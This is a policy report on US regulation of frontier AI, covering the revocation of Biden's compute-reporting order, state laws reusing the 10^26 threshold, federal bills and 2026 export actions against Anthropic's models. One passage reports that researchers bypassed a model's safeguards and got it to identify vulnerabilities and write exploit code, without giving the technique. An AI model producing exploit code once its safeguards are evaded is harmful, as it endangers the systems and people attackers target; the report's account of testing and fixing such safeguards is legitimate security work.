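In the first order, Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". His examples were diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and he gave no reason that concerned AI. In the second order, he called the existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and wrote that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

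The complaint about ideology has little to do with the reporting scheme, whose interim list of safety tests left out bias and discrimination. The complaint about innovation is more relevant, because answering BIS's questions would have taken time from a developer's safety staff. But Trump gave no example of a model that the scheme had delayed or prevented.

Defenders of the scheme had made their case before Trump took office. In its September 2024 press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that under its proposed rule the country "continues to foster innovation while safeguarding against potential abuses". Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the rule would require very little of companies. Their best argument was that without mandatory reports, officials would learn of a large training run in advance only if the developer chose to tell them or the news leaked. BIS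 had weakened this argument by never showing publicly that it had learned anything new from the January 2024 survey.

### The duty to report and the January 2024 survey

Biden had addressed his order to the Secretary of Commerce. A company's duty to answer questions came from the survey that BIS sent it under section 705. The revocation ended the Secretary's duty to require reports "on an ongoing basis", but it did not release a company from answering a survey it had already received.

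For most recipients this made no practical difference, because their answers had been due almost a year earlier. A company that had ignored the survey was in theory still in breach, because neither of Trump's orders excused past failures to respond. But prosecution was very unlikely, since the administration had just called the policy behind the survey a barrier to innovation.

BIS could lawfully have sent developers a new survey the day after the revocation. Both of Trump's orders provide that they do not impair "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", and Barack Obama's 2012 order, which gives Commerce the power to use section 705, was not among the 78 actions Trump revoked. A company could not have refused to answer on the ground that Trump had revoked Biden's order, because both of Trump's orders also provide that they create no rights enforceable against the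 government. The obstacle was political, since officials who sent such a survey would have been acting against the President's stated policy, and he could have ordered them to stop.

### The proposed reporting rule

A proposed rule has no legal force, so companies had no duty under this one before or after the revocation. The revocation removed BIS's main stated reason for the rule. In its summary of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had described the reporting requirements as being "under" Biden's order. But the revocation did not withdraw the proposal. Proposals have no expiry date, and an agency normally withdraws its own by publishing a notice.

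The government gives each rule an identification number so that the public can follow its progress. The number for this one, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), is 0694-AJ55. Agencies also list the rules they are working on in an agenda that the government publishes twice a year. The public record of the reporting rule runs as follows:

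| Date | Record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Federal Register | Proposed rule, open for comment |
| December 2024 | Last agenda under Biden | Final rule stage |
| September 2025 | First agenda of Trump's new term | Final rule stage |
| July 2026 | Online federal regulations | Not added to Part 702 |

The December entry, in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), suggests that BIS still hoped to finish the rule. Surprisingly, the September 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule at the final stage, nearly eight months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The new agenda also included plans to rescind a Biden rule on exporting AI chips, so officials had not simply reprinted the old one.

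Even so, the entry is weak evidence that BIS meant to issue the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025), the final rule stage covers "other final actions" as well as final rules, and listing a rule does not commit an agency to completing it. Commerce later abandoned at least four other rules on the September 2025 list, including one on exports of brain-computer interfaces, according to a summary of the department's 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

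BIS may have left the reporting rule on the list through inertia, or to keep the option of issuing it later. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under an order Trump signed on 31 January 2025, an agency generally needs advance approval to issue a rule that is missing from the latest agenda.

The rule's status in 2026 is less certain. A summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn, but covers only rules that affect international trade. The firmest conclusion is that BIS never finalised the proposal and apparently had not withdrawn it by September 2025.

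The separate proposal on foreign customers of American cloud providers had also reached the final rule stage by December 2024. It is not on the September 2025 list. But that list gives only highlights, so BIS may have postponed the proposal rather than dropped it.

A later administration could try to finish the reporting rule, but it would probably have to invite comments again, because the original comments and BIS's estimate of how many companies the rule covered both date from 2024. BIS would also have to justify the rule under section 705 alone, unless a President signed a new order.

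### Submitted information and voluntary testing

Trump did not tell BIS to delete the information companies had already reported. Federal agencies may destroy records only on terms approved by the National Archives, so the revocation alone did not allow BIS to discard that information. Section 705's confidentiality rule also continued to protect it, because the rule comes from the statute rather than the order.

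The answers soon lost much of their value, since a training run planned in February 2024 had probably been finished, changed or cancelled by early 2025. Descriptions of how a company guarded its model weights may have stayed accurate for longer, so the security risk that Representative Mace raised in 2024 did not end with the revocation.

The AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on section 705 or Biden's order.

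The new administration could have closed the institute itself more easily, since Commerce had set it up after Biden signed his order and no statute required it to exist. Instead, Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it as the government's contact for voluntary testing. The government therefore still had access to models from companies that had agreed to provide it, but no longer used its power to question other companies.

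### Why the scheme was easy to end

Section 705 allows the government to demand information but does not require it to. Congress had never told Commerce to use the power on AI developers, so nobody could have sued to make BIS continue. And because BIS had not issued a final rule, there was no regulation to repeal. Trump could therefore end the reporting requirement with one line in a list of revoked orders.

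BIS had just over three months between the end of the comment period and the inauguration, and only about 50 comments to consider. It spent part of that time on export controls, issuing two major rules on AI chips in mid-January 2025. If it had also finished the reporting rule, Commerce would have needed another rule to repeal it. Rules under the Defense Production Act are exempt from the usual federal rulemaking procedures, but the Act itself normally requires a published notice and at least 30 days for comments. Commerce would also have had to explain the repeal, and a court could have set it aside if the explanation was arbitrary.

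A plaintiff with standing to bring that case would have been hard to find, because the repeal would have relieved the covered companies of a duty. An advocacy group would have had to show that it was harmed when the government stopped receiving confidential reports that the group could never have read.

Congress could have acted faster under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both houses, with the President's signature. A rule finished in late 2024 would have been recent enough, and Republicans controlled both houses in January 2025. Cancellation under the Act also bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. The reporting scheme might therefore have been harder to revive if BIS had completed its rule, because a future administration would have needed a new law, whereas it now needs only section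 705.

One of the January 2025 export rules shows what can happen to a regulation that a new administration dislikes. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January, divided the world into three groups of countries and set different licensing terms for exporting advanced chips to each. Commerce took almost two years to remove it:

- On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it. It stopped enforcing the rule, but the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).
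- In late February 2026, Commerce sent a draft rule on chip exports to other agencies for comment. It withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters.
- On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule on remote access to chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its changes also "formalize the rescission" announced 18 months earlier.

The delay seems to have come from the administration's trouble settling on a replacement. Legal procedure does not explain it, because export control rules are largely exempt from the requirement to take public comments. The administration also kept only some of Biden's rules. The second January rule, on checks and reports by chip manufacturers, was still in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

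A final reporting rule would therefore have given the scheme only limited protection. BIS could have announced that it would not enforce the rule, and most developers would probably have stopped reporting. But the duty to report would have remained in the regulations, backed by a criminal penalty, until Commerce repealed it, and some cautious companies might have kept reporting. A later administration could have resumed enforcement without issuing a new rule.

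### Compute figures in other federal rules

The AI Diffusion Rule also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the rule required a licence to export chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The requirement for weights applied to models trained with more operations than the threshold, unless the developer had published the weights.

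The rule was a heavier burden than reporting because a developer would have needed permission before sending its model weights to servers in many foreign countries. The rule was based on export control law, so revoking Biden's AI order did not affect it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and BIS announced the rescission two days earlier. The licence requirement for weights therefore had almost no practical effect. The November 2026 rule presumably removed it from the regulations along with the rest.

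Commerce imposed an export control on AI models in June 2026 but did not set a compute threshold. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Naming the models avoided any dispute over how to count operations, but officials could name only models they already knew about.

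A Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese technology companies kept its compute figures after the revocation. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and rests on a different Biden order, signed in August 2023, which is not on Trump's list of 78. The rule restricts American investment in companies that develop certain AI systems, partly according to what the systems are for and partly according to training compute:

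| Training compute of the AI system | Consequence for the American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations | Must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10^24, using mainly biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10^25 operations | May not invest |

The general threshold for a ban is a tenth of Biden's general reporting threshold, while the biological threshold for a ban is ten times Biden's. The notification threshold is low enough to cover quite small models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which took about 17 times that many operations to train.

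The Treasury rule also requires the American investor, rather than the developer, to determine the amount of training compute. The investor may have little evidence beyond a Chinese company's word about how much computing it has used or intends to use, whereas a developer reporting to BIS would have known its own training compute.

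## The 10^26 figure in state laws and bills

Four states have written the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order into law: California in September 2025, New York that December, and Illinois and Connecticut in 2026. California, New York and Illinois use it to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Connecticut uses it mainly to decide which companies' employees get protection when they report dangers. All four laws came after Trump revoked the order, but legislators began copying the number while the order was still in force.

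### California's first attempt, SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance clause would have helped the law cover equally capable models that needed less compute as training methods improved, but developers would have had to predict a model's test scores before training it. Legislators removed the clause later that year.

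The bill's final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener also borrowed the order's cluster threshold. Anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

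The bill would have required developers to do much more than report. According to a 2024 California State Assembly committee analysis, they would have had to assess the risks of their most advanced systems under the oversight of a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down, and the Attorney General could have sued them over serious harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

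Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to the threshold, among other things, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 figure.

### What SB 53 took from the order

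The law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That wording comes directly from Biden's order, but Wiener, who also wrote this bill, changed most of the text around it.

Biden's order left it unclear whether a model above the 10^26 threshold also had to fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model. SB 53 covers a model only if it exceeds the threshold and is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. These criteria omit the order's references to tens of billions of parameters and to dangerous capabilities. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models, so a specialised protein model falls outside the law however dangerous it is. The law also has no threshold for computing clusters.

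SB 53 settles two other questions that the order left open. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it has not yet reached that total.

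The wording still leaves a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations and appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing on the model to reach the threshold, and neither company has. Read literally, the law covers the model but requires nobody to report on it. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause would not have closed this gap, because it applied only where the original model was already covered.

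The duties depend on a company's size as well as its computing. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, with basic facts such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large frontier developer, whose revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also:

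- publish a safety framework and follow it
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its transparency reports
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, so a new company that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little could train a model far above 10^26, ignore its duties and face no fine under that provision. Biden's order had no revenue test, so it would have treated such a company like any other.

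SB 53 also requires different information from Biden's order. The order required companies to report training runs before they began and to say who held the finished weights. California requires neither, so its officials might first learn of a new model from a summary of internal risks or when the developer releases it. But the public can read most of what companies produce under SB 53, whereas the federal reports were confidential.

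### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original text (New York Legislature, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost of the final training run from average cloud prices at the start of training.

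Combining the two tests raises the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. At Clark's 2024 estimate of $104 million for 10^26 operations, a model meets both tests at almost the same point. If prices fell by half, 10^26 operations would cost $52 million, and a developer could use about 1.9 × 10^26 before the law applied. Under a fixed operations threshold alone, falling prices would bring smaller companies within the law, so legislators may have seen the cost test as protection for them. The cost test would also have left more models outside the law just as training methods were making each operation more productive.

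The original act did cover one kind of efficient model, those made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It applied to the smaller model if the larger one was over the threshold and the smaller one cost more than $5 million to train.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a bill to align it with California's law followed on 6 January. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

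The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It also drops the strictest part of the original, a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

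New York kept a few provisions of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will leave out those with revenue of $500 million or less. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the list could become the first official public record of which companies have crossed 10^26, since Commerce never provided one.

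### Illinois and Connecticut

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, this made Illinois the third state to impose transparency and safety reporting on large developers and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law again uses California's definition. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before final passage, scheduled the audits to begin in 2028 and required companies to publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report.

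| | 2023 order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Foundation models above 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Fine-tuning | Not specified | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the main duties | Same | Same |
| Reports go to | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
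| Time to report an incident | No such duty | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Published by companies | Nothing | Safety framework, transparency reports | Same | Same, plus audit findings |

The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, so details may differ in the final act.

Connecticut's SB 5, also from 2026, is a 39-section law mostly about other subjects, such as companion chatbots and automated hiring. According to the law firm Hunton, it puts the 10^26 figure in its definition of a frontier developer instead of defining a frontier model separately. The definition covers anyone who trains, or intends to train, a foundation model with that much computing, and the law gives employees of all such developers basic whistleblower protection. Its provisions take effect at different times between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

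### Why legislators kept the number

In the 16 findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature explained why there should be a threshold but not why it should be 10^26. It wanted to learn about risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged Newsom's point from the veto, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem to future legislation.

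After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice on frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they judged training compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes and making sure that officials could update the threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged Wiener to expand SB 53, which had been narrower.

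SB 53 follows the experts' advice only in part. It combines compute with revenue, but the revenue test can only reduce a company's duties. The experts recommended using several measures partly because compute alone can miss dangerous models that took fewer than 10^26 operations, and nothing in the law's definition covers those models.

An earlier draft would have used the 10^26 figure to identify developers, then required them to publish a transparency report "for each released model", including smaller ones, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law as passed requires those reports only for frontier models. Legislators also limited the safety frameworks to large frontier developers and let developers that make less than $500 million publish a less detailed transparency report, according to a later Assembly analysis. These changes probably made the bill easier for industry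 to accept, but they also made the exact number of operations matter much more, because models below the threshold were left out.

Timing probably also helped the number survive. In 2023 Biden's officials chose a figure higher than the compute used to train any model on the market. By mid-2025 Epoch AI's list included two models with estimates above 10^26, so the figure seemed to identify frontier models fairly well. Companies had also spent more than a year working out how to count operations for the federal scheme, and switching to a different number would have lost that familiarity for no obvious gain.

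New York and Illinois adopted the figure mainly for uniformity. New York replaced its own test with California's as part of Hochul's agreement with legislators, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the resulting laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifiers in New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard built by the states, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Developers benefit considerably when three states use one definition, but each new law that copies it makes it harder for any one state to correct.

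### How the figure can change

Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce replace the 10^26 figure without Congress. California, New York and Illinois have given no official that power. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the figure by regulation from 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill.

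California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute meets the first two criteria well, but it is hard for outsiders to check because their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Revenue is easier to check, at least for public companies, but is a poor guide to any particular model. The department must also follow a federal definition if one exists and suits the law's purposes.

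Starting in 2028, New York's new office will use its annual reports to recommend changes. It can also write rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, because it is in the statute. The engrossed Illinois bill provides for recommendations starting in 2029.

Leaving the decision to legislators protects companies from sudden changes but also makes the threshold slow to change. California's first recommendations are due less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if the department proposes a lower figure at once, the legislature would have to pass a bill, and the other states would have to do the same to keep the laws uniform.

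### A leading model just below the threshold

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million has trained Model A with 3 × 10^26 operations. It then trains Model B from scratch with 9.5 × 10^25. Better methods and data make Model B more capable than Model A and among the best in the world.

The company is a large frontier developer because of Model A. Model B is not a frontier model, and most of the duties in both laws follow the model:

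| Duty for Model B | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover it in the safety framework | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report on release | No | No |
| Summarise risks from internal use | No | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | Encouraged, not required | No |
| Protect safety staff who report a danger | Yes | No such provision |

California's whistleblower protection covers warnings about Model B because it is in a separate chapter, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size. An employee responsible for assessing serious risks could tell the Attorney General that Model B was dangerous, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The company must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. California officials could therefore learn about Model B from an employee even though the company had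 no duty to tell them anything. The engrossed Illinois bill also protects whistleblowers, but it defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models, so its protection may not cover a warning about Model B.

The company might have bound itself to do more. SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and a company can write a framework that covers all its capable models, whatever their training compute. If it then ignored the framework for Model B, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken the law. The company would reply that the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and that the chapter limits catastrophic risk to risk from frontier models. The company probably has the better argument on the wording.

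New York's office might try to fill the gap with its power to add reporting requirements, but a rule about Model B would be hard to reconcile with the act, which "shall only apply to frontier models". The company's disclosure statement would not help much either, because it identifies the developer and its owners but does not describe its models.

If the company had produced Model B by training Model A further, Model B's total would include Model A's 3 × 10^26 operations, and Model B would be a frontier model under both laws. If Model B had instead been distilled from Model A, meaning trained on its outputs, Model A's operations probably would not count, because distillation creates a new model rather than modifying the old one. New York's original act would have covered the distilled version.

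Computing used for later updates also counts toward the total. If the company gives Model B another 6 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning six months after release, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26. The updated model is then a frontier model, and the company must publish a transparency report when it releases the update. An addition of about six per cent would trigger every duty the company avoided at the first release, perhaps with little change in what the model can do.

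A company that had trained only Model B and planned nothing larger would be outside both laws, including the whistleblower rules. The federal reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would not have covered that company either, but it would have let officials ask the owner of both models about Model B.

### Bills in other states

Massachusetts came closest to joining the four states in 2026. Senate bill 2630 reproduces California's text, including its definitions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate later put frontier AI provisions into an economic development bill and added a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country.

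The House version has no such provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, and the bill will die if they do not finish by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The Senate's provisions use the same terms as the earlier bill, such as "large frontier developer", so they probably use the same number.

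Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets its threshold in dollars rather than operations. A large developer must, among other things, have built a foundation model with computing costs of at least $5 million at market prices, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025). At Clark's rate, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. LegiList's *HB 4668* shows the bill still in a House committee in March 2026, and there is no sign that it has moved since.

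The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A model qualified if it took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer near the threshold would have had an incentive to count its operations in a way that gave a higher total, the opposite of its incentive under SB 53. There is no sign that the bill became law.

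| Bill | Test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Senate 2630 and the economic development bill | 10^26 in the first, probably in the second | Economic development bill in negotiation between the chambers |
| Michigan, House Bill 4668 | Cost of computing | No known progress since March |
| Illinois, SB 3444 | 10^26 or a cost above $100 million | No sign of enactment |

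Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also considered bills on catastrophic risks from foundation models. Utah's failed on 6 March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). In July, Levi and colleagues counted three states that had imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, and neither Nebraska nor Tennessee was among them.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

The figure also appears in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar developers from releasing such a system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. Biden's order set no such condition on release. The bill has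 not become law.

Much of the federal effort has gone into stopping state laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill but failed.

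Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws the administration considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws.

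The order could not cancel SB 53 or any other state law, because a President has no general power to repeal state legislation. The task force can sue only under an existing federal law or a constitutional rule, such as the limits on states' power to burden interstate commerce. By revoking Biden's order, Trump had also removed a possible ground for challenging state laws. If BIS had completed its reporting rule, a developer might have argued that state reporting duties interfered with a federal scheme. That argument would have been hard to win, since a company can usually send two reports, and there is now no binding federal reporting scheme for state law to interfere with.

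California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that follows those federal rules then satisfies California's. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the federal rules must also require independent audits.

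Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as Trump's order, and state legislatures have slowed only slightly since. They had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Most of these laws do not concern frontier models, and the drop could have many causes.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years and, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), "nationalize the frontier-model governance approach" of the states. If the sponsors also adopt the states' definition, the bill would write into federal law the 10^26 figure that Biden set by executive order and Trump revoked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)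 reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill by September, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

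### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. A broad ban on state AI laws that puts nothing in their place now looks unlikely to pass. A national standard that replaces some state laws is more plausible, since a Democrat co-wrote the June draft and the largest developers want uniform rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could produce a federal standard.

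Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for light regulation, because the administration has said it prefers a light approach and the new Congress wants more regulation. A bill close to SB 53 might satisfy both. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, and the leading developers already have to comply with it in California.

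New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

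## Federal access to frontier models after the revocation

After Trump revoked Biden's order, officials who wanted to examine a new model relied on voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a larger voluntary system. It selects models by their hacking ability rather than the computing used to train them.

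The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials wanted hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to use such models to repair their systems before attackers obtained similar models.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It gave the Commerce Department, which had run Biden's reporting scheme, only a consulting role. The three agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".

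The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but the director probably also decides whether a particular model exceeds it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
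- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, rather than before its public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. According to IAPP, an unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. The order sets no penalty for staying out of the framework.

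### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5 only to a few partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees and people inside the United States. Export control law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

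Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including some of its competitors', could do the same. This account comes from the company the directive restricted, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

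The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Cooperating before release evidently did not assure a developer that it could keep a model on the market.

On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos or Fable, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to the public the next day.

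By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made commitments that included detecting and addressing security problems.

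### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

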